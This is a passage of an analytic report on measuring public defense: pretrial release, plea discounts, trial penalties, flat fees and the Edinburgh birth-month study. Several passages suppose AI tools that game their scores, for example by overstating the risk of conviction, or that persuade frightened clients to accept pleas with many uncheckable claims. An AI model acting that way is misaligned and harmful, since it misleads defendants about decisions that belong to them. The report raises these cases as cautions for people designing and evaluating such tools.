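| Out of jail within three days | 72.3% | 71.6%* | 52.5% | 57.2% |

Adjusting for charges and other traits makes the effects slightly larger. In Hays, the share with any condition rises to 51.7% and the share with strict conditions to 25.2%. In Potter, release within three days rises by 11.1%. New arrests did not change in either county. Missed court dates and the way cases ended also did not change in Hays.

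Naufal and colleagues think the bail reductions were mostly too small to change who could pay. They also suspect that judges in Hays lowered bail in exchange for more and tougher release conditions. They conclude that earlier studies with weaker designs overstated how effective lawyers are at this stage, and that the effect depends on local factors nobody understands well. One such factor may be the information judges have. Pittsburgh's lawyers could point to a risk score that supported release, while the Texas judges didn't have the defendant's criminal record.

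The trial provides little evidence on whether release prevents convictions, because it tracked final results only in Hays, where the lawyers did not increase release. Also, only about a quarter of the cases there had any charge resolved within a year.

### Help that goes beyond the hearing

In Santa Clara County, California, defendants normally first saw a lawyer at arraignment, two to five days after arrest. In a pilot in early 2020, public defenders met some clients before that hearing. The lawyers contacted prosecutors, looked for evidence that might disappear, and sometimes arranged for someone to pick up a client's child from school. They also kept working on the case afterward. The office had enough staff to offer the service only to people booked at certain times each week, on a rotating schedule. Lacoe, Fischer and Raphael (2023) evaluated the pilot in *The Effect of Pre-Arraignment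 Legal Representation on Criminal Case Outcomes*.

Of 600 eligible cases, 101 fell on program days, but the lawyers reached only 40 of those clients. People booked on program days were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to be released before trial. Since only some of them received the service, Lacoe and colleagues scaled the difference up roughly threefold, much as in the correction for the Philadelphia murder cases. They estimate that early representation raised the release rate by 28 percentage points and the dismissal rate by 36, and lowered the conviction rate by 27.

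These numbers are too large to take literally. J-PAL's *The Impact of Pre‐Arraignment Legal Representation on Pretrial Release* gives a baseline release rate of 74%, and a 28-point increase would push that above 100%. The clients the lawyers reached may have started from a lower rate, but estimates based on 40 clients are bound to be rough. In a check designed for small samples, the effects on dismissals and convictions narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The study is good evidence that early help works, but its estimates of how much are unreliable. The county has since expanded the service to six days a week.

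In 2017, Philadelphia's public defender tried having staff called bail advocates interview people soon after arrest and pass what they learned to the lawyers arguing for release. *Enhanced Public Defense Improves Pretrial Outcomes and Reduces Racial Disparities* (Heaton, 2021) used the random shuffling of the advocates' shifts to compare nearly 100,000 cases. On average, the advocates did not reduce detention, but their clients were 64% less likely to violate bail and 26% less likely to be arrested again. An office that judged the program only by its release rate would have missed these benefits. Interviews with lawyers and advocates suggested that the improvements came about because bail magistrates better understood each defendant's risks and needs, and because defendants felt they had been treated fairly.

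### When an early result can stand in for a later one

An early result is useful as a proxy if a change in it reliably predicts the change in the later result. For release and convictions, the relationship is:

**Change in convictions = (change in release × effect of release on conviction) + effect of everything else the tool changes**

Release is a tempting measure because a change in detention is much easier to detect than the resulting change in convictions. In Allegheny County, the lawyers cut immediate detention by about 5 percentage points. If each detention avoided lowers the chance of conviction by 14 points, as in Harris County, convictions should fall by 5 × 0.14, or 0.7 points. That is probably an overestimate, since the Harris figure is for people who spent more than a week in jail. An experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the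 drop in detention, but about 80,000 in each to detect a 0.7-point drop in convictions, which few offices could manage.

The prediction also depends on whom the tool gets released. In Harris County, detention raised the chance of conviction by about 20 percentage points for trespassing and 21 for assault, but only 3 for drunk driving, where a breath or blood test usually settles whether the person is guilty. The effect was about twice as large for people with no earlier charges as for people with some. A tool that freed 100 people accused of drunk driving would get the same release score as one that freed 100 people accused of trespassing, but would prevent far fewer convictions.

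The last part of the formula is the least reliable. In Santa Clara, a 28-point increase in release would predict a drop in convictions of about 4 points, far less than the 27 that the study estimated. Some of the difference is probably noise, but some may come from the lawyers' other work, such as finding evidence early. Release also does not reliably predict even whether new arrests will rise or fall. In Philadelphia, new arrests fell although release did not change, and in Allegheny County, theft arrests rose along with release.

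Bail amounts, which are available even sooner, are a worse proxy. They fell in Hays County, and nobody got home faster.

Release is therefore worth measuring mainly because being at home benefits the client, whatever happens later. Release is weak evidence that a tool will improve the verdict or keep the client out of trouble.

### How a tool scored on release would go wrong

The easiest way to get a reluctant judge to agree to release is to offer strict conditions. Suppose that out of 100 similar clients, a judge would free 60 without special conditions, and 6 of them would later return to jail for breaking the ordinary rules. If the lawyer offers an ankle monitor, a curfew and weekly drug tests, the judge frees 75, but 30 of them break the rules and return to jail. A tool scored on release would recommend offering the conditions because more clients are freed at first, even though only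 45 would stay out, compared with 54 without the conditions.

The danger is real, although the numbers are invented. APPR summarizes a study that matched 291 people with court-ordered drug tests to 748 without them. Those with tests were about half as likely to complete supervision and more likely to be arrested again. Judges may order tests for people they already worry about, and matching can't fully correct for that. Still, a lawyer should know whether a client can keep to a condition before offering it. Someone who works nights may be unable to obey a curfew, and the tool won't have that information unless somebody asks the client.

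A tool can also score well by helping people who don't need help. In Allegheny County, about 55 of every 100 defendants would have avoided jail without the new lawyers. If a tool chose 20 of those 55 for a lawyer's attention, all 20 would go home, a success rate of 100%, but the tool would have changed nothing. If it chose the 15 whose time in jail the lawyers could plausibly shorten, about 5 would avoid jail as a result, a success rate of 33%. The tool therefore has to predict for whom a lawyer makes a difference, rather than who will get out. Developers can learn that only by comparing similar people with and without a lawyer, ideally by introducing the tool at random. Santa Clara's program used a simple rule that helped, concentrating on people still in jail a day after booking.

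A score based on release also leaves out what happens after the client leaves jail. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced missed court dates and new crimes while the case was pending. People in jail have little opportunity for either. A released client who misses a hearing can be arrested on a warrant and returned to jail, with less chance of getting out the next time.

Many missed court dates look preventable. APPR describes a survey of people jailed for missing court in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah. Among those who gave a single reason, 32% had not known about the date, 28% had no transportation and 19% forgot. A tool could text clients the date and courtroom, or warn the lawyer that someone needs a ride, but a score based only on the bail hearing would not reflect this help. An office could instead count the days each client spends in jail between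 arrest and the end of the case, including any return to jail, and record missed hearings and new arrests separately.

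## Guilty pleas and the size of the plea discount

Most convictions come from guilty pleas. A defense office can measure its pleas by the plea rate, which is the share of clients who plead guilty, or by the plea discount, which compares the offer with the sentence the client could expect from going to trial. The rate is easy to compute but is a poor measure of the quality of the defense. The discount is closer to what clients care about, but it depends on the chance of conviction at trial and the sentence that would follow, which nobody knows in advance.

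### How common guilty pleas are

A prosecutor might drop two of three counts or promise to recommend probation in return for a guilty plea. Offers often have a deadline, and a later offer may be worse. If the client accepts, the judge asks him in open court whether he understands the rights he is giving up and whether anyone has threatened him. In many deals the prosecutor promises only a recommendation, so the judge can still impose a longer sentence.

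The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* lists 66,662 people sentenced in federal court in the year to September 2025. Of these, 97.7% had pleaded guilty. The rate was 99.7% for immigration offenses and 74.8% for murder.

These figures leave out everyone who avoided conviction. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and District* covers 82,042 defendants whose cases ended in the same year. Of these, 5,336 had their cases dismissed, and judges and juries acquitted only 192. The choice of denominator can change the plea rate considerably. In the companion table, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense*, guilty pleas account for 96% of fraud convictions but only 88% of all fraud defendants. A tool that got more fraud cases dismissed would lower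 the 88% figure but barely change the 96% figure.

*The Real Problem with Plea Bargaining* notes that a strong system of trials before a judge alone seems to reduce plea bargaining, so an office's plea rate partly depends on the local court system.

### Skilled lawyers and overloaded lawyers

In Philadelphia murder cases, public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often than appointed lawyers' clients and received life sentences far less often. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, found a weaker version of this pattern in federal court. Federal districts usually assign cases by rotation to either salaried public defenders or private lawyers paid by the hour. Iyengar kept only the districts and years in which traits such as race, age and offense did not predict which kind of lawyer a defendant got. That left about 45,000 cases from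 1997 to 2001.

Clients of appointed lawyers were nearly 1 percentage point less likely to plead guilty and more than 8 points less likely to plead to a lesser charge. Their expected sentences were nearly eight months longer. Iyengar attributes the gap largely to weaker bargaining and poor choices about which cases to take to trial. The gap might be smaller today, because the federal sentencing guidelines were binding then and a lesser charge was often the only way to get a shorter sentence.

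For three districts in California and Arizona, Iyengar also had data on lawyers' experience, pay and caseloads. The table shows how each was related to pleas and sentences.

| Difference between lawyers | Guilty pleas | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of experience | about 2 points more | about 5 months shorter |
| Pay one percentage point closer to the market rate | 3 to 5 points more | 4 to 6 months shorter |
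| Higher caseload, public defenders | about 6 points more | 3 months longer |
| Higher caseload, appointed lawyers | about 2.6 points more | nearly 7 months shorter |

The plea rate rises in every row, but sentences also rise for public defenders with higher caseloads. Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Taken literally, ten more years of experience would cut the average sentence by more than four years. Iyengar also warns that the caseload measure probably contains errors, partly because it leaves out appointed lawyers' paying clients. Still, it is plausible that the effects on sentences differ in direction. An experienced lawyer knows what offer a case should get and can tell when a prosecutor is bluffing. A public defender with too many cases has no time to prepare for trial, so the prosecutor has little reason to improve the offer. Appointed lawyers may benefit from a higher caseload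 because they get to know the prosecutors.

How lawyers are paid can also lead to pleas they put no effort into. A lawyer who gets a flat fee per case earns as much for a plea at the first meeting as for one reached after weeks of investigation.

A tool rewarded for guilty pleas could raise its score by imitating either the skilled lawyer or the overloaded one, and the overloaded one is much easier to copy. Rewarding a low plea rate would be no better, because it would encourage the habits of Philadelphia's appointed lawyers.

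### Bargaining in the shadow of trial

The usual theory of plea bargaining is that both sides bargain "in the shadow of trial", meaning that they base the deal on what they think a trial would bring. In its simplest form, an offer is acceptable to the defendant if

**Offer < chance of conviction × sentence if convicted**

The product on the right is the expected sentence at trial. It doesn't need a separate term for acquittal, because the sentence is then zero. A client with a 60% chance of getting 10 years has an expected sentence of 6 years, so any offer below 6 years is better than a trial on average. The discount is the share of that expected sentence that the offer saves:

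**Discount = 1 − offer ÷ (chance of conviction × sentence if convicted)**

An offer of 4 years gives 1 − 4 ÷ 6, or 33%.

The rule assumes that the client is risk-neutral, which here means finding 6 certain years exactly as bad as a 60% chance of 10. A client who dreads the full 10 years might accept 7, and one who likes to gamble might refuse 5. A trial also has other costs, such as lost work and legal fees. *An Explicit Test Of Plea Bargaining In The "Shadow Of The Trial"* (Bushway, Redlich and Norris, 2014) shows how to add these to the formula. If the risk-neutral client would serve an extra six months to avoid them, the highest acceptable offer rises from 6 years to 6.5.

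As a score, the discount fails even if everyone bargains exactly as the theory predicts:

| Situation | Chance of conviction | Sentence if convicted | Offer | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10 years | 4 years | 33% |
| The prosecutor adds charges | 60% | 15 years | 4 years | 56% |
| The tool overstates the risk of conviction | 90% | 10 years | 4 years | 56% |
| The lawyer weakens the prosecution's case | 40% | 10 years | 3 years | 25% |

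When the prosecutor adds charges, the score rises from 33% to 56%, although the client would still serve 4 years. A tool that calculates its own score can get the same increase by telling the client that conviction is almost certain. The only change that helps the client lowers the score. In the last row, the lawyer has found a witness, cut the chance of conviction to 40% and got a year off the offer.

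Prosecutors add charges to get pleas. Criminal Legal News recounts *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), in which a prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years for forging a check and threatened charges that carried a life sentence if he refused. Hayes refused and got life, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. He had originally faced at most ten years, so even if conviction was certain, the offer was a 50% discount from the maximum. If a life sentence counts as 40 years, the threat raised the discount to 88%, though the offer was still five years.

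Scholars disagree about whether to call the gap between plea and trial sentences a discount for pleading or a penalty for going to trial. *Distinguishing Plea Discounts and Trial Penalties* argues that the answer depends on the baseline, which it defines as the sentence the defendant should receive whether or not there is a trial. If four years is the right punishment for what Hayes's modern counterpart did, a four-year offer contains no discount, whatever the prosecutor threatens. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* similarly argues that when someone turns down five years and gets twenty, much of the injustice comes from the law that allows twenty years, which would still exist without plea bargaining.

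### How well the theory fits

Bushway and colleagues tested the theory on 1,585 American prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges, using a hypothetical knifepoint robbery. The case had 16 versions, which varied in whether there was an eyewitness, a confession or a DNA match, and whether the defendant had a long criminal record. Each participant saw one version at random, estimated the chance of conviction and the likely sentence, then named the plea sentence they would find acceptable.

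On average, they put the chance of conviction at 64% and the sentence after trial at 10.2 years. The average expected sentence was 6.75 years. The average acceptable plea was 6.11 years, which is 40% below the full trial sentence but only about 9% below the expected sentence, close to what the theory predicts. Individual versions matched the theory less closely. With all the evidence and a long record, the acceptable plea was about 17% below the expected sentence. With no eyewitness, confession or DNA match and a short record, the acceptable plea was 3.26 years, longer than the expected sentence of 2.65 years.

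Defense lawyers and prosecutors followed the theory more closely than judges did. After a correction for people's habit of choosing round numbers such as 50% and 75%, a 10% rise in the chance of conviction raised the plea sentence that defense lawyers found acceptable by about 8%, and the one that judges found acceptable by less than 2%. Judges seemed to take a fixed share off the trial sentence, whatever the evidence. If real judges do the same, weak evidence will improve a defendant's deal much less in courtrooms where the judge has a large say in the deal.

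Respondents in the survey did not negotiate with an opponent, and no real defendant had to live with the result. Real cases have given the theory less support. Bushway and Redlich had earlier used felony case records to estimate what would have happened at trial to people who pleaded guilty. Plea sentences matched expected trial sentences across the whole sample but often differed widely from them for individual defendants. These individual differences are a serious problem for a tool that advises one client at a time.

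Bibas (2004), in *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial*, explains why individual deals might depart so far from the theory. Sentencing laws often set penalties in large steps, so a prosecutor may be unable to offer six years to a defendant with a 60% chance of a mandatory ten. Detention before trial also pressures defendants to plead. Defendants tend to be overconfident, and lawyers can correct for that, but some overcorrect because a quick settlement suits them. Innocent defendants are easier to bluff because they weren't at the crime and know less about the evidence.

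### Does going to trial bring a longer sentence?

According to Petersen (2023), most studies find that people who plead guilty get significantly shorter sentences than people convicted at trial. In their survey, Bushway and colleagues cite a good estimate, recent at the time, that the average plea sentence was 69% of the trial sentence. But this comparison leaves out everyone whom a jury acquitted. Abrams (2013), in *Putting the Trial Penalty on Trial*, argues that this makes it the wrong comparison. A client considering an offer has not been convicted yet and needs the average sentence across all trials, with acquittals counted as zero.

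Abrams calculated that average from 42,552 cases in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Among people who received a sentence, the average was 2.9 years after a trial and 2.4 years after a plea. When people who received no sentence were counted as zeros, the trial average fell to 1.25 years and the plea average stayed at about 2.4. After adjustment for the type of case, the number of charges and the defendant's age, race and sex, the trial average was still about 14 months shorter. Abrams concludes that defense lawyers should consider trials more often.

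Building that conclusion into a tool would be risky. Abrams had no measure of the evidence, and people with strong defenses have more reason to refuse a deal. Only 46% of the trial group ended up guilty, compared with an average of about 75% at trial in the country's 75 largest counties, a figure that Bushway and colleagues cite. A client facing strong evidence, such as fingerprints on the gun, doesn't have a 54% chance of avoiding conviction. The sentence averages may also include some probation terms, because they imply that about 97% of people who pleaded guilty had a sentence above zero, although only 59% went to jail or prison.

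Abrams also used the random assignment of judges to reduce selection bias. Defendants pleaded guilty more often before judges with more years on the bench, perhaps because lawyers could better predict those judges' decisions. The resulting estimate also favored trial, but Abrams acknowledges that it is imprecise.

Researchers usually have no record of the offers that defendants refused. Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse*, collected the first offers in 23,000 Philadelphia felony cases from 2012 to 2017. The sentences in the offers that defendants rejected were longer, on average, than the sentences they eventually received, even among those convicted at trial.

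This doesn't mean that the next client should refuse, because defendants probably turned down the worst offers, and many may have got a better one later without a trial. But the study does show a flaw in the usual method of estimating rejected offers from those that similar defendants accepted. Accepted offers tend to be the attractive ones, and Abrams and colleagues found that using them can even make a trial look harmful when it helped. A tool trained on accepted pleas would make the same mistake. First offers also carried longer sentences for Black defendants in otherwise similar cases, especially for those in jail before trial. A tool that learns what is normal from past offers will present longer sentences to those clients as normal.

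The trial penalty also seems to vary by crime. Hafetz and Allenbaugh (2025), in *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated*, argue that lawyers exaggerate it in most white-collar cases. Few offices could calculate their own figure, because prosecutors rarely keep plea offers in a usable form. The Urban Institute's *Prosecutorial Discretion and Decisionmaking in Plea Bargaining in Philadelphia* found that the best source was individual case files, which often had gaps. A defender's office could start by recording the date and terms of every offer it receives.

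### Innocent people who plead guilty

Under the shadow-of-trial rule, guilty and innocent clients get the same advice. An innocent client with a 20% chance of getting 10 years has an expected sentence of 2 years, so under the rule he should accept any offer below that. An offer of probation would count as a 100% discount, because it involves no time in custody.

Many innocent people accept such offers, at least in experiments. In *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma* (2013), Dervan and Edkins accused college students of cheating on a logic test. Some had cheated because a student secretly working for the researchers had asked them for help. All could confess and lose their compensation for taking part, or go before an academic board and risk a harsher penalty. About 89% of the guilty students took the deal, and so did 56% of the innocent ones. The study had only 76 participants and nobody faced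 jail, so 56% is not an estimate of how often innocent defendants plead guilty. In a later simulation by the same researchers, more innocent participants pleaded guilty when refusing meant detention before trial.

In the experiments in *Fairness and the Willingness to Accept Plea Bargain Offers*, however, innocent participants were less willing than guilty ones to accept an offer. Both groups also refused otherwise attractive offers that seemed unfair compared with others. A tool that treated every refusal of a "good" offer as a mistake would put the most pressure on innocent clients, who have the best reason to refuse.

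In 2015, the National Registry of Exonerations reported that about 15% of the roughly 1,700 exonerated people in its database had pleaded guilty. They included dozens of people in the Houston area who had admitted drug possession before a laboratory tested the evidence and found no illegal drugs. The true share of innocent people among those who plead guilty could be higher or lower than such figures suggest, because courts rarely reopen a case after a plea, especially when the sentence is short.

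The Houston cases also show that a simple tool could help by warning a lawyer, before the client signs a plea, that the lab results are still missing. Scoring the tool on the size of the plea discount would not reward that warning, because a quick offer of a few weeks in jail scores very well against a possible prison sentence.

### The right to competent advice about an offer

In two 2012 cases, the Supreme Court decided what happens when a defendant loses a good offer because of a lawyer's mistake. Galin Frye faced a felony charge in Missouri for driving with a revoked license. The prosecutor sent his lawyer two offers, including a misdemeanor plea with a recommended 90 days in jail. The lawyer never told Frye, and the offers expired. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and was sentenced to three years in prison.

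In the other case, *Lafler v. Cooper*, Anthony Cooper had shot a woman in Michigan and turned down a plea offer of 51 to 85 months in prison. His lawyer had reportedly told him that the prosecution couldn't prove intent to kill because the bullets had hit her below the waist. A jury convicted him, and he got 185 to 360 months.

The Court ruled five to four in both cases that the right to a competent lawyer covers plea offers. Lawyers must tell clients about formal offers, and a fair trial does not automatically cure bad advice to refuse one. But the defendant must show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer, that the prosecutor and judge would have gone through with it, and that the result would have been lighter. In *Taming Negotiated Justice*, Bibas (2012) welcomed the decisions as the end of four decades in which the Court had left plea bargaining almost unregulated.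 Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the majority was inventing a new field of constitutional law.

*Missouri v. Frye* suggests measuring the share of plea offers that reach the client, complete and in plain language, well before the deadline. This is one of the few plea measures that a tool can hardly distort. The measure suggested by *Lafler v. Cooper* is harder to apply because the lawyer in that case delivered the offer but misjudged the law. Experienced lawyers would have to grade the tool's legal advice. They should be as strict about advice to accept as about advice to refuse, because a client who accepts a bad deal can't point to a specific lost offer, as Frye and Cooper could.

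### Predicting the trial

The simplest way for a tool to estimate the odds is to use averages from past trials. Dallas Justice's *Plea Deal vs. Trial in Federal Court*, a law firm's online calculator, gives federal defendants about an 8.7% chance of avoiding conviction at trial and a sentence about 1.8 times as long if they lose. If the 1.8 is right for a particular client, a trial brings a shorter expected sentence than a plea when the chance of conviction is below 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 56%. The average chance of conviction, about 91%, is well above that, but a particular client's chance depends on the evidence, which the averages don't include. The firm describes its tables as baselines for past defendants.

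Researchers have tested language models as jurors, judges and prosecutors. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors*, models gave an average probability of guilt of 64%, against 59% for human participants, but voted to convict 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the humans. Suppose a lawyer treated each share of guilty votes as the chance of conviction for a client who faces 10 years if convicted at trial and has a plea offer of 4. The expected sentence at trial would be 2.1 years based on the models' votes and 4.9 based on the humans', so a trial would look better than the plea only if the lawyer used the models' votes. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) see simulated juries as a promising tool for trial lawyers but set out the risks. For plea advice, an office should at least compare a model's predictions with real verdicts before any client relies on them.

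Models can also be too consistent. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two invented cases varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. A client will get one judge, who may be among the harshest, so a narrow range of predictions would understate the risk of going to trial.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models act as judges and found that the number of arguments on each side had a small but significant effect on 12 of the 20 models. Some favored the side with more arguments and others the side with fewer. A lawyer who types in five defense arguments instead of two might therefore get different odds for the same case.

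Some models may also lean toward the prosecution. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had a ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 legal memos from real police reports about common low-level offenses. They had expected to find racial bias, but the study takes its subtitle from the prosecutorial bias they found. A defense tool with the same bias would overestimate the risk of conviction and make poor offers look generous. Prosecutors have also begun to use AI to draft charges. If the drafts include more charges than a person would have filed, the threatened trial sentence will rise, and so will every discount calculated from it.

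### When a tool persuades the client

Skipping these predictions and counting how many clients follow the tool's advice to accept an offer would reward persuasion, and AI is now very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again.

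The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

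The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in its review of other research, also cites large experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the person.

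A criminal case supplies plenty of facts for this kind of persuasion. A chatbot rewarded for accepted plea offers could send a client thirty claims in ten minutes about the dangers of a trial, and the client could check almost none of them. A chatbot trained on client ratings might make the opposite mistake and tell the same client that he has a winning case.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring for politics but not for guilty pleas, because a client who changes his mind after five months may already be in prison, and he can rarely withdraw a plea after sentencing.

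The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and none of them risked anything comparable to a prison sentence. Defendants may be harder to persuade because so much is at stake, or easier because they are frightened and have nobody else to ask. The experiments can't show which is true, but they are reason enough not to reward a tool for acceptance.

An office could reduce the danger by keeping a lawyer in the conversation and having the tool write short messages that present the reasons for refusing an offer as fully as the reasons for accepting it. It could then test the tool on volunteers with invented cases, giving half of them the reasons to accept first and the other half the reasons to refuse first. If the order changes how many accept, the tool is influencing a decision that belongs to the client.

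## Speed, caseloads and hours per case

A guilty plea can end a case months before a trial would. Courts, defense offices and software vendors have reasons to count an early end as progress. The usual measures are the days from the lawyer's appointment to the disposition, the cases each lawyer closes in a year, and the hours spent per case. All three improve when a lawyer works more efficiently or does less for the client.

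Courts want speed because a trial that collapses at the last minute wastes the day of everyone who came. The Scottish Government's *Evaluation of the Reforms to Summary Criminal Legal Assistance and Disclosure* lists "quick and simple in delivery" among the aims of reforms that raised defense lawyers' fees in 2008. A later Scottish pilot got prosecutors and defense lawyers to discuss the evidence sooner. The Edinburgh Reporter's *New case management initiative to roll out to all courts in Scotland* (2024) reports an estimate that the pilot, if run nationwide, would have led to almost 3,300 fewer scheduled trials and 50,000 fewer orders for police officers to come to court, but neither figure measures whether defendants did better or worse.

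Defense offices have a more urgent reason to want speed, since new cases arrive whether or not the old ones have ended. An office that can't refuse cases has to close them faster or do less work on each. In May 2025, San Francisco's public defender, Manohar Raju, told his staff to turn away some new clients because workloads were too heavy. According to Marketplace's *Why are public defenders chronically overworked?* (2026), he was later fined $26,000 for contempt, and at the start of December 2026 he was still waiting for the result of his appeal.

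For vendors, the attraction is that they can time a task in an afternoon. Verdicts may take a year.

The average time to disposition can mislead because it covers only cases that have ended. Suppose a lawyer has ten clients, and eight plead guilty after 30 days. The other two fight the charges, and their cases are still open at the end of the year, so her average is 30 days. When those two are acquitted after 400 days, her average rises to 104 days, and the acquittals make her look slower.

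### When a fast ending helps the client

A dismissal in the first week is better for a client than the same dismissal in the seventh month, after a dozen missed shifts and a long curfew. A client in jail has even more reason to want his case to end quickly, but the value of speed to him depends on what he gives up for it.

Suppose a client will get 60 days in jail whether he pleads guilty now or loses at trial. The trial is 90 days away, and there is a 20% chance that the prosecutor will drop the case before then. If he is out on bail, a plea means 60 days in jail and waiting means 48 on average. If he is in jail and can't get out, a plea still means 60 days but waiting means 90, because he will have served more than his sentence before the trial starts. Judged only by time in custody, he should wait if he is on bail and plead if he is in jail, but a tool that minimized days to disposition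 would recommend a plea either way.

The second client may still want to wait if he is innocent. He could also make a better argument for release, an option the tool would miss.

### Flat fees in North Carolina

The clearest evidence on what happens when lawyers have a financial reason to hurry comes from *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021), a working paper on appointed counsel in North Carolina. Until June 2017, nearly every county in the state that used appointed counsel paid these lawyers by the hour. Six counties then switched to a flat fee per case in a pilot that the legislature hoped would lower spending and make it more predictable.

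Officials based the fees on the average time that each type of case took. An ordinary misdemeanor paid $185, which equals 3.4 hours at the old rate of $55 an hour, and lawyers in the six counties had been averaging 3.3 hours. A typical case therefore paid about the same as before, but lawyers no longer earned another $55 for each extra hour they worked.

Lee used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the 74 counties that kept hourly pay from the change in the six counties over the same period. This removes statewide trends if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before the switch. The data cover about 165,000 misdemeanor cases from 2015 to 2019.

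| Result | Average before the switch | Estimated effect of flat fees |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the lawyer reported | 3.7 | −11% |
| Days until the case ended | 106 | −25% |
| Case closed on the day lawyer and client met | 12.0% | +4.3 points |
| Guilty plea | 40.1% | +4.7 points |
| Convicted of any charge | 44.6% | +4.7 points |
| Convicted of the top charge | 28.7% | +4.4 points |
| Case dismissed | 53.4% | −4.0 points |
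| Incarcerated | 12.6% | +4.6 points |

In relative terms, the chance of closing a case on the day of the first meeting rose by 36% and the chance of incarceration by 37%. Lee measured whether defendants went to jail but not for how long. The maximum misdemeanor sentence in North Carolina is 150 days.

The rise in jailing is too big to come from the extra convictions alone. Before the switch, about 28% of convicted defendants went to jail. If the same share of the newly convicted had gone to jail, the jail rate would have risen by 1.3 points instead of 4.6. So most of the increase probably came from people who would have been convicted anyway and now got a worse deal.

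An 11% cut in hours is only about 25 minutes per case. The true cut may have been larger, because lawyers reported their own hours. In a state survey, over 46% of appointed lawyers said they billed for fewer hours than they had worked, often to avoid the humiliation of a judge cutting the bill in open court. Flat fees removed that pressure, but also the reason to keep careful records, so the figures for days and same-day closings are better evidence of reduced effort than the reported hours.

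With only six pilot counties, chance is a serious concern. To test for it, Lee picked six counties at random 1,000 times, each time treating them as if they had switched. Fewer than 1% of these simulated pilots produced an effect on incarceration as large as the real one, compared with about 7% for convictions, so the evidence for an effect on incarceration is stronger. Lee also found no sign that more defendants had hired private lawyers or that the number or mix of cases had changed.

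Lee cites an earlier study with conflicting results, a 2018 working paper by Benjamin Schwall on South Carolina. After the state switched to flat-fee contracts, appointed lawyers' hours fell by 48%, but defendants' results did not change. Lee's design is stronger because the whole of South Carolina switched at once, leaving no counties for comparison. Still, the conflict is a reason not to assume that each lost hour does a fixed amount of harm.

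The pilot did not save money on defense. Lee estimates that it put about 211 more people in jail each year in the six counties, at a cost of roughly $600,000 if each stayed a month. A developer who rewards a tool for every closed case would give it the same incentive that the flat fee gave lawyers.

### A birth-month experiment in Edinburgh

Salaried lawyers can also close cases early. Scotland's first public defender office, a pilot in Edinburgh, opened in 1998 and needed clients quickly. For almost two years, people born in January or February who faced minor charges there could not have a publicly paid private lawyer and were told to use the new office. People born in November or December kept their choice. In *Does mode of delivery make a difference to criminal case outcomes* (2004), Tata, Goriely and colleagues used court records on about 2,600 cases to compare the results.

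Assignment by birth month should have been almost random, but private lawyers undermined it. They obtained exemptions for clients they already represented, and some worked unpaid to keep a good client or to spite the new office. Of the defendants born in January or February who had a lawyer, 60% used a private one for all or part of the case. The evaluators therefore compared the clients the office actually represented with private lawyers' clients born in November or December, and adjusted for recorded differences. This loses much of the protection against bias that assignment by birth month offered, so the study is closer to a good observational study than to a randomized experiment.

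The office's clients pleaded guilty earlier. About 65% of their cases ended at one of the first two hearings, compared with 59% of the private lawyers' cases, and the gap was wider after adjustment. The adjusted odds of conviction were 52% higher for the office's clients, which raises the chance of being convicted of something from around 83% to 88%. Their earlier pleas brought no visible reduction in punishment. Both groups went to prison at the same rate, 15% to 16%, for an average of about 86 days.

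Prosecutors sometimes dropped a case if the defendant didn't plead guilty early. They abandoned about 2% of cases at the first hearing and 16% of those that reached the day of trial, when they found out whether their witnesses had come. Defendants who wait that long probably face weaker evidence, so the chance for someone considering an early plea may be lower than 16%. An early plea also spared clients months of worry and made them less likely to wait in jail. Whether those benefits were worth giving up the chance that the case would be dropped depended on the client.

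The way lawyers are paid explains some of the difference. One of the office's lawyers said that in private practice he might earn £25 for settling a case on the spot, but £500 for entering a plea of not guilty and settling it a few days later. His salary at the office removed that incentive to wait, although waiting had incidentally helped some clients.

The office's clients also had less trust in their lawyers. 83% of private lawyers' clients said they would use the same firm again, compared with 46% of those sent to the office and 60% of those who later chose it freely. Resentment at having no choice therefore explains only part of the gap. Clients did not complain of pressure to plead guilty, but some thought their lawyer had been too neutral.

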